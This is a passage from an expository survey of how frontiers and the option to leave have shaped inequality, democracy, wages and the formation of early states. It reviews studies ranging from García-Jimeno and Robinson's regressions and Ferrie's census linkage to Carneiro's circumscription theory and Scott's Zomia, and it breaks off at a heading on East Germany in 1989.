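To test the conditional thesis, García-Jimeno and Robinson estimated the equation

y = α + βF + γC + δ(F × C) + error,

where y is the outcome, F is the share of the country that was frontier, and C is a score for constraints on the executive in 1850. A score of 1 means that the ruler had unlimited authority, and 7 means that a legislature or similar body was at least the ruler's equal. The effect of the frontier is β + δC. If Turner was right that free land works everywhere, β should be positive and δ about zero. If the conditional thesis is right, δ should be positive.

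For income, on the narrow measure, the estimates were β = −13,849 (standard error 7,836), γ = −3,657 (2,229) and δ = 11,844 (3,016). Only δ is clearly different from zero. In a country with C = 1, the effect of the frontier is −13,849 + 11,844, or about −2,006. This compares a country that is all frontier with one that has none, so ten more percentage points of frontier are associated with an income about $200 lower. The table gives the same calculation for other scores and for democracy.

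| Constraints on the executive in 1850 | Income per person, 2007 | Democracy score, 1900–2007 | Democracy score, 1950–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nine countries) | −$201 | +0.54 | +0.89 |
| 3 (Costa Rica and Colombia, among others) | +$2,168 | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| 7 (United States and Canada) | +$6,906 | +1.30 | +0.32 |

*Difference that goes with ten more percentage points of frontier, narrow measure.*

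The income results fit the conditional thesis best. With all three maps of the frontier, its benefit grows quickly as constraints on the ruler increase. The harm to countries with unchecked rulers is much less certain, because the estimated harm falls from $201 to about $6 with Butland's map. The estimates support the claim that a frontier would not have made Haiti and El Salvador richer, but not García-Jimeno and Robinson's stronger conclusion that it would have made them poorer.

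Between 1900 and 2007, larger frontiers go with higher democracy scores at every level of constraints. The difference is greater where constraints were stronger, but the evidence for this interaction is marginal (δ = 1.263, standard error 0.708). It disappears for the years after 1950 (δ = −0.941, standard error 1.120), although a larger frontier still goes with more democracy. Turner's simple version therefore fits the years after 1950 as well as the conditional one does, and the table's last column is not proof that frontiers helped the worst-governed countries most. The conditional thesis does not hold for inequality either. Larger frontiers and stronger constraints each go with more equal incomes, but when the interaction is added, no estimate is clearly different from zero.

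Twenty-one countries are too few to prove much. Only the United States and Canada scored 7, and Canada's score dates from 1867. Honduras scored 5, and the other countries scored near the bottom of the scale. Almost all the equation's evidence about frontiers under governments with strong checks on their power therefore comes from two neighbours with a British colonial past, which differed from the rest in many other ways. The frontier measure also counts a square mile of the Atacama Desert the same as one in Oklahoma. García-Jimeno and Robinson call their findings tentative and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

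### The frontier of Granada

A much older frontier allows a closer comparison, between towns in a single region of Spain. Castile conquered most of Andalusia in the thirteenth century, but the neighboring Muslim kingdom of Granada held out until 1492. *Historical Frontiers and the Rise of Inequality* (Oto-Peralías and Romero-Ávila) compares towns on the Castilian side, which Castile settled under threat of attack, with towns on the Granada side, which it settled after the danger had passed.

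The Castilian crown at first offered small and medium-sized holdings to free peasants, who were to occupy and defend the land. The Muslim population revolted in 1264, and the crown expelled it. In 1275 the Marinids, from Morocco, began a series of attacks. Settlers took refuge in the towns, and tax exemptions failed to attract enough new settlers. The crown turned to the military orders and then to the great noble families, who defended the frontier in return for great estates and the right to govern them. Nobles could run the courts and often levy local taxes, and they used their power to cap farm wages.

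By 1787, 87% of agricultural workers on the Castilian side had no land, compared with 72% on the Granada side. In the 1750s, the richest person in a Castilian town received on average more than twice as much income per square kilometre of the town's territory as the richest person in a Granadan town. The share of towns governed by nobles, the church or the military orders was also 23 percentage points higher on the Castilian side. These gaps remained when Oto-Peralías and Romero-Ávila looked only at towns within 25 kilometres of the old border, where soil and climate are more alike. Land was still more concentrated on the Castilian side in 1982.

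The study compares two ways of distributing conquered land, and the dangerous frontier produced the worse one. Both sides were very unequal, so this is not a comparison between an oligarchy and a democracy of small farmers. Like America, Castile had empty land and too few people, but peasants could not safely live on that land. The crown also depended on armed landowners, as the Russian state did when it bound its peasants to the land.

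Oto-Peralías and Romero-Ávila see their results as consistent with the conditional frontier thesis, but the history they describe complicates it. In that thesis, a country's politics are settled before it hands out the land, whereas in Castile the frontier itself shifted power towards the nobles. The United States held its territory largely by settling it, as the Castilian crown had first tried to do.

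### Individualism and concentrated wealth

Turner thought that the frontier changed people's characters as well as their circumstances, making them individualists who disliked control and saw the tax collector as an oppressor. To test this part of the thesis, Bazzi and colleagues counted the years between 1790 and 1890 in which each county lay within 100 kilometres of the frontier line and had fewer than six people per square mile. This total frontier experience averaged 18 years and reached 63 in some counties.

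No one surveyed attitudes at the time, so Bazzi and colleagues used children's names instead. Parents who avoid the ten most common names in their part of the country may care less about fitting in. To keep immigration from distorting the results, they looked at children of American-born parents, and to account for misspellings, they checked the results with names grouped by sound. About 63% of young children in settled counties had uncommon names, and the share was 2.2 percentage points higher on the frontier.

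Bazzi and colleagues found evidence both that individualists moved to the frontier and that living there made people more individualistic. They treated uncommon children's names as a sign of individualism. Children whose families took them to the frontier were 3.2 percentage points more likely to have an uncommon name than children in settled areas, and the frontier cannot have influenced those names because parents chose them before the move. Families who left the frontier had given their children more common names than those who stayed. To isolate the effect of frontier life, the researchers followed the same families over time. Parents chose less common names after arriving than they had before, and men who had spent more of their childhood on the frontier than their brothers later gave their own children less common names.

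Hirschman worried that exit removes the people most likely to complain. If the least conformist families went west, the East may have lost some of its critics, though an unusual name is weak evidence that someone would have protested.

The differences have lasted. Each extra decade of frontier experience is associated with a one-percentage-point increase in the share of people who want to cut federal spending on the poor, which is about 9% overall. It is also associated with property tax rates 3.3% below average and a Republican share of the presidential vote about 2 points higher between 2000 and 2016. Sparse population explains part of this. When Bazzi and colleagues compared pairs of counties with nearly the same population density, the results for names and votes held up, but those for property taxes and attitudes to government were no longer statistically significant. Among Black respondents,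 they found no effect on attitudes to redistribution and regulation, which they attribute to slavery and the barriers that followed it, since these kept most Black Americans from the opportunities of the frontier.

Historians criticised the article sharply on Twitter, and Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis*, a blog post by a sympathetic social scientist, defends it. The post concedes that Turner at best glossed over genocide, and suggests that presenting the research as a test of his thesis may have put readers off. Bazzi and colleagues had themselves written that Turner idealised the frontiersman, left out women and minorities, and described land that Americans had taken by violence as free. The post also raises the possibility that the myth of the frontier, rather than the frontier itself, produced the attitudes. People in old frontier counties may have learned from schoolbooks and politicians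 to think of themselves as pioneers. Much of the evidence from nineteenth-century names predates Turner's essay, which counts against this as a full explanation, but the myth could still have helped the attitudes survive.

As Broadstreet points out, the article does not test whether the frontier made America democratic. It also does not measure how concentrated wealth is in the old frontier counties. Its findings suggest that frontier culture restrains governments more than it restrains the rich. Where most families own similar farms, there are few large fortunes for opposition to redistribution to protect. In an economy with very rich people and companies, the same opposition keeps their taxes low and their businesses lightly regulated.

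Frontier individualism has sometimes worked against the rich. Jackson attacked the national bank as an engine of aristocracy, and Turner traced the Populist agitation of the 1890s to areas that had recently been frontier. But Turner noted in a later essay that settling the Far West took more capital than a small farmer had, both to irrigate the arid land and to exploit the region's minerals. Westerners still admired the self-made man, and Turner thought this admiration and the size of the resources had created ideal conditions for "captains of industry".

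## Whether western land was a safety valve for eastern workers

The idea that eastern workers would refuse low wages while they could go west was older than Turner's essay. Its supporters compared the West to a safety valve, which lets steam out of a boiler before it bursts. In the 1840s land reformers used the idea to argue for free western farms, and they won over Horace Greeley, editor of the *New York Tribune*. *Homesteading, 1862-1882*, a chapter in a history of federal land law, describes their reasoning that immigrants crowding into New York and other industrial centres, and families struggling on the hillside farms of New England, formed a pool of labour that kept wages low, hours long and jobs insecure. The reformers expected free land to draw these people west. In 1852 the *Tribune* predicted that it would "stiffen wages" all along the Atlantic slope.

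### Three versions of the thesis

The safety-valve thesis holds that western land relieved pressure on workers in the East. It could have done so in three ways:

1. **Workers left.** Unemployed or badly paid wage earners went west and became farmers.
2. **Farmers stayed out of the cities.** People from eastern farms took western land when they would otherwise have competed for city jobs.
3. **Employers feared losing workers.** The mere possibility of going west raised wages and dampened unrest, even if few workers went.

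Workers who left escaped their employers' power, but those still in the factories gained only if enough had gone to make labour scarce. If farmers stayed out of the cities, employers had fewer applicants and had to pay more, even though none of their own workers had threatened to leave. Western land disciplined employers in the strict sense only if they feared losing workers. In all three cases the same people still owned the factories. Western land might have limited what owners could take from their workers, but it gave the workers no say in how the factories were run.

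The people who obtained western farms became landowners. Libecap (2018) argues in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*, based on the existing literature, that widespread landownership moved political and economic power away from elites, a shift that had not happened in England.

Historians have argued much about whether city workers went west. Even if they did not, western land could still have acted as a safety valve in two other ways. It could have drawn away people who would otherwise have competed for factory jobs, such as a farmer's son who moved from Vermont to Iowa instead of applying to a Massachusetts mill. Employers may also have paid more to keep workers who could threaten to leave. The threat had to be believable, so the cost of starting a farm matters even if no workers went west.

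### The search for city workers in the West

Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison made the first serious attempt to find eastern workers who had moved west, in articles published in 1935 and 1936. They saw that the best method would be to take the names of wage earners from one census and look for them in the next, but this was impractical at the time, so they searched western newspapers for mentions of people who had moved there from a few New England cities. They concluded that urban labourers were too small a part of the westward movement to detect. Ferrie (1997) points out in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* that their method could find only labourers whom a local newspaper had mentioned.

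The estimates in Fred Shannon's *A Post-Mortem on the Labor-Safety-Valve Theory* (1945) suggest that cities were a safety valve for the countryside. Shannon estimated that in the late nineteenth century at least twenty farmers moved to town for each industrial worker who moved to the land, and that ten farmers' sons went to the city for each one who became the owner of a new farm.

Shannon's ratios are strong evidence against the idea that workers left in large numbers. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the West kept farmers out of the cities, because that depends on how many more would have come if there had been no western land. If every farmer's son who acquired a new farm would otherwise have gone to the city, eleven would have arrived for every ten who actually did, a modest increase of a tenth.

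### What a farm cost

Land was the cheaper part of starting a western farm. In 1796 the federal government sold no tract smaller than 640 acres, which cost $1,280. Michigan State University's *Settlement of the New Frontier* reports that the minimum purchase fell to $100 in 1820 and to $50 in 1832, when a buyer could take 40 acres. A farmhand in Ohio earned $5 to $15 a month plus board, so $50 was three to ten months' wages.

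Turning land into a farm cost much more than buying it. Oliver's *Costs of Starting a Farm in Illinois in 1843* lists the costs for 80 acres. The land was $100, but fencing it and dividing it into fields cost $288, breaking the soil $200, and seed corn and wheat $70. The total was $658 before the settler had bought a horse or built a house. A family could save much of this by splitting its own rails and doing its own ploughing, but it still needed food while it did this work.

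In a 1941 article, the economist Clarence Danhof put the cost of making an 80-acre farm in the 1850s at about $1,000. An average industrial worker in the North earned about $247 in 1849. If he saved a fifth of that, or $49 a year, he would need about 20 years to reach $1,000. With 5% interest he would need about 14 years, or about 23 if he saved only a tenth of his wages. A man who started at 20 might therefore reach the frontier in his thirties or forties, if he was never ill or out of work for long. Danhof concluded that eastern mechanics took only a small part in the migration west.

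The Homestead Act of 1862 removed the price of the land but left most of the other costs. North Dakota Studies' *Homestead Farms* reports one historian's estimate that homesteading in Dakota still cost about $1,000 for the journey, seed, livestock and living expenses until the first harvest.

Still, a worker did not have to save the whole sum in the East. The *History of Public Land Law Development* describes plentiful jobs on western construction crews and in growing towns in the 1850s. Many people there saved enough in a year or two to start as tenants or to buy a farm with a mortgage. A worker who took this route needed the fare and something to live on, which he might save in one or two years instead of 14. But he would start out working for an employer and might then have a landlord or a lender. In 1880 tenants ran about a quarter of the farms in Illinois, Missouri, Iowa and Wisconsin.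 Some tenants needed so much equipment and livestock that they were already small capitalists.

Libecap describes how poor Europeans in colonial times made a longer journey by giving up their freedom and working five to seven years for whoever had paid their passage. Between 300,000 and 400,000 white men may have come to the American colonies this way. People without savings can therefore reach a frontier if someone lends them the cost, but the lender may gain a great deal of power over them.

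### Following men from one census to the next

By the 1980s economists could search the censuses as Goodrich and Davison had wished to. Richard Steckel (1989) found that only 9.5% of migrants to the frontier came from non-rural places. But he traced households backwards from 1860 to 1850, which over-represented men who were already heads of families in 1850. In the rural households of his sample, only 3.7% of the males were under 25, the age when people move most.

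Ferrie traced 4,938 men and boys from 1850 to 1860, a sample whose ages closely matched those of the population. He counted everywhere west of the 90th meridian, which runs through Illinois, as frontier. People from towns and cities made up 33% of the sample in 1850 but 24% of those who had moved to the frontier by 1860. The difference was smaller among labourers, with those from towns and cities making up 29% of all labourers and 27% of the labourers who moved. City workers were therefore less likely to move than country people, but they were still a substantial share of those who did.

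Labourers from the largest cities were more likely than average to go west, as the safety-valve thesis predicts, but this finding rests on only 13 labourers from cities of 50,000 or more. A regression using the whole sample gives it some support. Labourers in general were 2.9 percentage points less likely to move than rural craftsmen and white-collar workers, while labourers from places of at least 10,000 people were 2.7 points more likely. The difference between the two groups of labourers disappeared once Ferrie controlled for the wealth each person could expect to gain by moving. Labourers from the larger places gained more on the frontier than others did, which may be why they went.

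Ferrie's definition of the frontier includes New Orleans and San Francisco, so some of these labourers may have moved from one city job to another rather than to a farm. He found similar results with two other definitions, including one limited to counties that first appeared in the census between 1840 and 1860.

Ferrie estimated that moving to the frontier raised the growth of a person's real-estate wealth over the decade by 45%. He also found that the people who moved would have accumulated less than those who stayed if both groups had lived in the same place, whether on the frontier or in the East. So the frontier seems to have helped people with relatively poor prospects, as the reformers had hoped.

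The gains look less impressive in dollars. Ferrie compared 20 men who left cities of at least 10,000 people for Iowa or the Far West with 196 who stayed in such cities. The average value of the migrants' real estate rose from $30 in 1850 to $680 in 1860, while the stayers' average rose from $709 to $2,770. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from $679 to $2,090.

A second sample, from the 1860s, gives the thesis less support. Among men from three counties around New York City, 5.4% moved to the frontier, compared with 9.3% of the city men in the 1850s. The 16 who went started with an average of $3,448 in real estate, against $2,432 for the men who stayed, and lost an average of $596. That group is too small to settle much, and the Civil War disrupted both migration and fortunes. But if western land did help poor city workers, it may have helped them most in the 1850s, before the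 government began to give it away. Ferrie called his results too weak to overturn a century of scholarship.

### Whether the West raised eastern wages

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, economists and historians including George Murphy, Arnold Zellner and Ellen von Nardroff argued that it did not matter who went west. As Ferrie summarises their case, the departure of some easterners must have kept city wages higher than they would have been, unless the two regions' markets for labour and goods were completely separate. If farmers leave Vermont, the remaining farms need workers and fewer Vermonters look for work in Boston. This view largely won the debate among economists.

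*The Productivity Consequences of Market Integration* (Rothenberg, 1992) recounts a similar argument by the economist Peter Temin. In Temin's argument, free land makes each farm worker more productive, so farmers bid up wages, as Domar's landlords did, and manufacturers must pay more to keep their own workers.

The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose that 30 of every 100 city workers were farmers' sons, and that without the West there would have been a tenth more of them, as in the calculation from Shannon's ratio. The city would have had 103 workers. If each extra 1% of workers lowers wages by 1%, the West raised wages by about 3%. Immigration could have reduced this gain, because free land and higher wages both attracted Europeans, many of whom stopped in the eastern cities. If they filled two of the three missing places, the gain would shrink to about 1%.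 These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how western land could have raised wages by so little that workers would barely have noticed.

The claim that employers feared losing workers is harder to test, because nobody recorded the wage rises that employers granted to prevent departures. Ferrie provides indirect evidence, estimating that when a person could expect wealth to grow 50 percentage points faster on the frontier, the chance of moving there over the decade rose by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 7.7%. If city workers responded as weakly to a fall in wages, an employer could let pay fall well behind western opportunities and lose few workers. The estimate covers all kinds of migrants and measures real estate, not wages, so it cannot rule out a stronger response among skilled workers with savings.

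Greeley's own complaint also counts against a strong effect, because he found wages low and hours long at a time when the government sold land for $1.25 an acre. Free land after 1862 did not prevent major strikes either. In 1877 a railway strike spread through much of the country, and state and federal troops helped put it down, though strikes might have been worse without the West.

### Expansion and conflict at home

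In *The End of the Myth* (2019), the historian Greg Grandin applies the safety-valve idea to national politics. He argues that expansion allowed Americans to put off conflicts over race and inequality. Leaders could answer demands for change at home by promising more land, and later more trade and influence abroad. Settlers and soldiers directed their violence at people beyond the border. Grandin traces this pattern from the removal of Native peoples through the wars with Mexico and Spain to the twenty-first century. In his account, the Iraq war and the 2008 financial crisis discredited the promise of endless growth, the anger turned inward, and the proposed wall on the Mexican border replaced the frontier as the national symbol.

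Greeley expected western land to strengthen workers against their employers. If Grandin is right, it also protected the power of the wealthy, because people who hoped for a farm or a share in national growth had less reason to demand a share of existing wealth. An employer might have to pay slightly higher wages but still benefit overall if the frontier also made strikes and redistribution less likely.

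The most obvious difficulty for Grandin's argument is the Civil War, which expansion helped to cause. The *History of Public Land Law Development* explains that southern politicians opposed free homesteads because the new territories were moving towards statehood without slavery, and free land would bring in more settlers and threaten the South's control of the Senate. A defender of Grandin can reply that expansion only postponed conflict and that the war was the result of the delay. But if the safety valve theory can explain both quiet years and violent ones, no event could count against it. Grandin's account is more persuasive about how politicians used the promise of expansion than about how much conflict expansion prevented.

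Danhof's *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) lists Franklin Roosevelt and several of his allies among those who cited the loss of the frontier to justify economic legislation. In a 1932 campaign speech in San Francisco, Roosevelt said that workers who lost their jobs in the East could no longer start again on the western prairie. He also warned that about 600 corporations controlled two-thirds of American industry, and he wanted government to restrain them. If Danhof and Shannon were right, few eastern workers could have afforded to settle on the prairie even when the frontier was open, so they had already needed some other protection from their employers.

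## Flight from early states

An eastern factory worker needed years of savings to start a western farm, but villages in most of the Amazon basin could move far more easily, because the forest had room and almost any part of it would grow their crops. Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, argued that states first arose where farmers could not move away this easily. He defined a state as a central government over many communities, with the power to collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and enforce laws.

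### Carneiro's theory

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro thought that war, rather than voluntary union among villages, had created states, because he knew of no independent community that had given up its sovereignty without being forced to. But people also fought wars in many places where no state formed. Carneiro's explanation was that conquest led to lasting rule where people were circumscribed, meaning that desert, mountains, sea or neighbours enclosed them and made it hard to flee.

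Even in the more crowded parts of Amazonia, villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart. They often fought for revenge, for prestige or to capture women, but rarely over land, because they had enough of it. The losers could move to another part of the forest and live about as well as before, and the winners could not effectively stop them. In the bargaining model, w was close to y and c was low, so a conqueror could take almost nothing.

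The coast of Peru has about 78 short, narrow valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. Carneiro thought that villages there first split and spread, as in Amazonia, until they had filled the good land. They then farmed it more intensively, with terraces and irrigation, but the population grew faster than the supply of fields, and villages went to war over land. A defeated village now had nowhere to go. If the winners let it stay, they made it pay tribute, so it had to grow more food. Some winners absorbed the losers into their own political unit. The resulting chiefdoms conquered one another until one ruled the whole valley. Stronger valleys then conquered weaker ones, and the process ended with the Inca empire.

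The tribute supported a ruling class. Men who had distinguished themselves in war governed the conquered villages, and their captives became servants and slaves. Others who had lost their land moved to the growing towns and worked for people who lived on taxes.

Carneiro had to explain apparent exceptions such as the Amazon River itself, where sixteenth-century travellers found large villages and chiefs who ruled several communities, although forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind them. He replied that yearly floods made the riverbank much better farmland than the forest, and that the river was full of fish and turtles. Those who lost wars could leave only for a poorer life, so many submitted. He also adopted the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's idea that neighbours can enclose people as a desert does. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages at the centre of the territory had less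 room to move than those at the edge, and had more wars, larger populations and stronger headmen.

These additions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. Carneiro used them to explain early states in northern China and the Maya lowlands, where deserts and mountains did not strictly enclose the farmland. If fertile soil and nearby villages both count as enclosure, a researcher can find some enclosure almost anywhere a state arose. Carneiro also admitted that his account of coastal Peru was partly inference.

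Stocker and Xi'ao (2019), in *Early State Formation*, rejected Carneiro's theory completely and argued that the earliest states grew up near river mouths with plentiful wild food. Their explanation is closer to his than they suggest, because people who leave a rich fishing ground lose access to its fish. Dickson, in *Circumscription by Anthropogenic Environmental Destruction*, made the friendlier criticism that Carneiro had treated the environment as fixed, when early farmers had helped to enclose themselves by cutting down forests and letting salt build up in the soil.

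### Rain and the power of the pharaohs

The Nile valley was one of Carneiro's examples of enclosed land, but the land around it was drier in some periods than in others. The Egyptian state formed during the driest spell of the last 8,000 years, as people moved into the valley from land that was turning to desert. In *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development* (first circulated as "Pharaoh's Cage"), Mayoral and Olsson (2024) asked whether later pharaohs lost power when life outside the valley became easier.

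When rains were good outside the valley, people could live better there by herding, so a pharaoh could take less from the valley's people before they left. A pharaoh who still demanded the old amount would lose people, along with the taxes that paid for soldiers and officials.

Egypt suits this test because the valley and its surroundings got their water from different weather systems. Monsoon rain in Ethiopia fed the Nile floods, while winter rain from the Mediterranean watered Sinai and the southern Levant. No reliable written record of either survives from the period, so Mayoral and Olsson used stalagmites, whose oxygen isotopes vary with rainfall. They estimated the floods from a cave in Oman and rain outside the valley from one near Jerusalem, and put each on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared these estimates with political events in 308 five-year periods between 2685 and 1140 BCE.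 They scored a period 0 if one king ruled throughout, 1 if the throne changed hands, and 2 if central rule had broken down.

Egypt was most stable when the floods were moderate. When they were among the lowest 5%, the odds of a worse stability score were almost ten times as high. Rain outside the valley mattered less, but its effect was in the direction that Carneiro's theory predicts. A one-point increase in this rain raised the odds of a worse score ten years later by about 25%. That estimate falls just short of statistical significance in the main version of the test but reaches it in some others. Egypt's territory also grew more slowly when more rain fell outside the valley. When the floods were extreme, rain outside the valley made no detectable difference.

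The Jerusalem cave provides only one rainfall reading every 28 years on average, and Mayoral and Olsson filled the gaps by assuming steady change between readings, so the data are weak evidence that the effect took ten years. The effect of outside rain is also no longer significant if a breakdown of central rule is counted the same as a change of king. Pyramid building follows the opposite pattern, since pharaohs who reigned in wetter times built more, perhaps because rain made it easier to quarry stone in the desert.

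Mayoral and Olsson call their results associations rather than proof of cause and effect. They also could not observe taxes or count the people who left, so the study gives some evidence that the option to leave weakened the pharaohs but cannot show that the farmers who stayed paid less tax. When central rule collapsed, several short-lived kings fought over the valley, so power was less concentrated but farmers were not necessarily freer.

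### Enclosed land around the world

Mayoral and Olsson also describe a 2020 study by David Schönholzer that tested circumscription worldwide. Schönholzer divided the map into a grid and compared the farmland in each cell with that in the cells around it. States were more likely to arise where the land was much better than the land around it. This measure does not depend on where states appeared, so it avoids the main weakness of Carneiro's looser definition.

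Schönholzer and Pieter François later combined this measure with archaeological records. The blog post *The Origins of States* reports that 76% of pre-state societies on enclosed land had public goods such as irrigation, roads or food stores, compared with 20% of the other societies. Trade and organised warfare were also more common on enclosed land. On the enclosed Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, these developments soon followed the start of farming. In the middle Ganges region, where people could leave more easily, the same developments took another 3,000 years.

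The order of events fits Carneiro less well. Public goods appeared before the state in every early state region. Organised warfare usually did too, but in Egypt and on the Kachi Plain signs of conflict appear only after the state had formed. Earlier wars there may have left no trace, but enclosure could also have led to states more peacefully than Carneiro thought. People who cannot leave have a stronger reason to improve the place where they live, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice would suggest, and they may have accepted a government that helped them do it.

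Schönholzer and François also looked for inherited rank. About a fifth of pre-state societies had it, and it was about as common where people could leave easily as where they could not. Easy exit may therefore have prevented states from forming without preventing inequality inside small communities. Their data leave out fishing and herding peoples, so the finding is uncertain.

### Crops that rulers could tax

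Farmers can also avoid a ruler by growing food that is hard to take. Grain is much easier to tax than cassava because it ripens at a predictable time and, once dry, is easy to store and carry. Cassava can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it, and it spoils soon after they dig it up.

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference explains where rulers emerged. Using several datasets that span thousands of years, they found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy but that productive land had no similar effect. The University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022) quotes Mayshar saying that hierarchy was more likely where cereals had a greater productivity advantage over roots and tubers. He called productive root crops a "curse of plenty" because they held back states and economic development, though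 someone worried about concentrated power could see the same crops as a protection against it.

Mayshar and colleagues argued mainly against the older theory that fertile land produced a surplus, which in turn produced rulers. Their finding also competes with Carneiro's theory, because a ruler who cannot find the harvest gains little from trapping the farmers. But the two explanations can work together. Mayoral and Olsson note that their own model would also apply if farmers avoided taxes by growing tubers instead of leaving. *The Origins of States* suggests that enclosure may account for the apparent effect of cereals, because people on enclosed land were much more likely to build food stores. Testing whether cereals had a separate effect would require comparing cereal and root farmers who were equally free to leave.

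### Governments that dug canals

Carneiro dismissed the theory that irrigation created states, because archaeologists had found that states in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico came before large irrigation systems. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) revived a version of this theory using evidence from southern Iraq. The Tigris and Euphrates reached their present courses through six sudden shifts after 5000 BCE (Broadstreet, *The origins of government and the state*). When a river moved away, families could no longer water their fields from it directly and needed shared canals.

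In slides, Heldring, Allen and Bertazzini (2023) compare areas five kilometres across between 3900 and 2700 BCE. Areas that lost their river were about twice as likely to become part of a state. This fits the idea that people formed governments to get canals. States that existed mainly to take food from farmers should have avoided this land, because it produced little without irrigation. People there also built canals and paid tribute, and Allen and colleagues interpret the tribute as payment for a service.

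This is good evidence that early rulers sometimes offered something in return for taxes, but not that their subjects could leave. Those who lost the river may have cooperated because other people already held the watered land nearby. Once their fields depended on a canal, whoever controlled it might have been able to charge more than it cost to run. A government that people wanted at first could then take advantage of their inability to leave.

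### The hills of Southeast Asia

In Southeast Asia, states and places of refuge existed side by side for centuries. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott argued that many hill peoples of Zomia descended from people who had fled the valley kingdoms, and that they had organised their lives to keep rulers out. Zomia is the historian Willem van Schendel's name for the highlands between Vietnam and north-eastern India, including parts of southern China.

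Valley kings needed people close to the court to grow rice, fight and build. Irrigated rice supports roughly ten times as many people on the same land as shifting cultivation in the hills, and a cartload of rice keeps longer and is worth more than one of potatoes or cassava. Growing rice also exposes farmers to the state, since officials can punish a village by burning its ripe crop. Kings raided their neighbours for more people, and in Siam officials tattooed commoners to show whom they had to serve. Many subjects fled taxes, forced labour and war.

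In Scott's account, the hills protected people who fled early states because armies and carts moved slowly over steep ground. Hill farmers moved their fields and grew root crops that soldiers could not easily find or burn. They lived in small groups that could split up, often without a permanent chief through whom a king could govern them. Scott even suggested that some groups had given up writing. These habits made it hard for a king to pursue people into the hills.

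*Zomia reconsidered* (2010) reports that the historian Victor Lieberman accepted part of Scott's argument, agreeing that hill peoples had shaped their own societies in response to the valley kingdoms as well as to nature. It is much harder to show that people adopted any particular custom to avoid the state. Shifting cultivation suits steep land and poor soil whether or not there is a state nearby, and people in the interior of Borneo practised it without a comparable kingdom to flee. Some hill families may also have had no choice, because stronger groups had driven them off valley land. New Mandala's reviewer (2010) valued Scott's book mainly for its questions and expected careful readers to finish it sceptical.

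The political scientist Anne Clunan objected that Scott romanticised people who used violence to keep states away. Some hill groups raided for slaves, so people who escaped a king were not always free from domination. Scott's history also gives little support to Turgot's hope that rulers would treat people better to keep them, because valley kings often replaced lost subjects by capturing others.

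### Control over people in Africa

Rulers across much of Africa faced a similar problem. In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst estimated that sub-Saharan Africa had 4.4 people per square kilometre in 1900, compared with 45.6 in China and 62.9 in Europe. According to a summary of the book by the research service GSDRC, thin settlement made people more expensive to control the further they lived from the capital. Before colonial rule, a state's territory extended only as far as its power. Most farmers relied on rain and had invested little in any particular field, so they could move away from a harsh ruler rather than fight. A village might also pay tribute, often in slaves, to several rulers at once.

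Open land limited these rulers' control of territory, but it did not stop them from dominating people. Because land was plentiful and people were scarce, a ruler gained more by holding people than by holding land, the same incentive Domar saw behind serfdom. *Slavery and the Early State in Africa* argues that men who wanted to found states depended on relatives, clients and slaves, and that slaves were the most reliable because they could not compete for power and relied on the ruler for their well-being. A captive far from home also had no relatives nearby to take him in, so the empty land around him was of little use for escape.

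Open land therefore protected free families but put others at risk of enslavement. A free family far from the capital might pay its rulers little and move if a chief became harsh. Rulers enslaved captives partly because free families were hard to hold, and they could use these captives to control other people. The extent of this varied between societies, and open land was not the only cause, since traders across the Atlantic and the Sahara also bought slaves.

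### How the refuges closed

Scott wrote that his argument about the hills as a refuge from the state no longer held after about the middle of the twentieth century. Until then, a valley army might take weeks to reach a hill village, and the rainy season could stop it. Railways and all-weather roads let governments bring in soldiers, officials and lowland settlers throughout the year, and take out timber and crops. Planes and helicopters reached places without roads, and officials in the capital could learn by telephone what was happening there.

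Colonial borders also closed refuges. GSDRC notes that in Africa, these borders no longer showed how far a state's power reached. A government could keep its claim to a province it barely governed until it had the means to take control. According to Teh in *The Fugitive Reflex*, the colonial powers had divided Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia, into territories by the time they left. People who fled one government across the hills now arrived in land that another government claimed.

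Clunan thought Scott was too quick to treat these societies as lost, because remote land, crowded cities and global trade still allow people to live partly outside state control. The Irrawaddy describes parts of upland Myanmar that remain beyond the central government's reach. But ethnic groups there have fought that government for decades, and defending a refuge with an army is far harder than moving a village to another part of the forest.

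## Emigration and political protest

The hills and forests no longer offer refuge from states, so most people who leave one state now have to enter another. This was easy for Europeans in the nineteenth century because the United States admitted almost all who came, and about 30 million settled there from 1850 onwards. Their departure could have weakened the people who stayed by removing likely leaders and supporters of protest, but it could also have strengthened them because workers with relatives in America could threaten to follow.

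### Emigration before the First World War

Hirschman argued in 1978 that emigration had weakened protest. Emigrants were dissatisfied in some way, and many were actual or potential anarchists, socialists and revolutionaries. He cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Immigrants also tend to protest little at first in their new country, so he thought migration had reduced protest on both sides of the Atlantic.

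Yet many of the countries people were leaving also extended the right to vote. Hirschman suggested that rulers risked less by giving the vote to the rest once some of the most discontented people had gone. He wondered whether the emigration of Greek, Portuguese and Spanish workers in the 1960s and early 1970s had eased their countries' passage to democracy in the same way.

If Hirschman was right, emigration can have a more lasting effect than the bargaining model allows, because people who have gained the vote can still use it after they can no longer emigrate. By the same reasoning, though, the new voters would have been less likely to vote against those in power. Hirschman offered the idea as a conjecture and said he had found no discussion of it in the histories of European emigration.

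### East Germany in 1989

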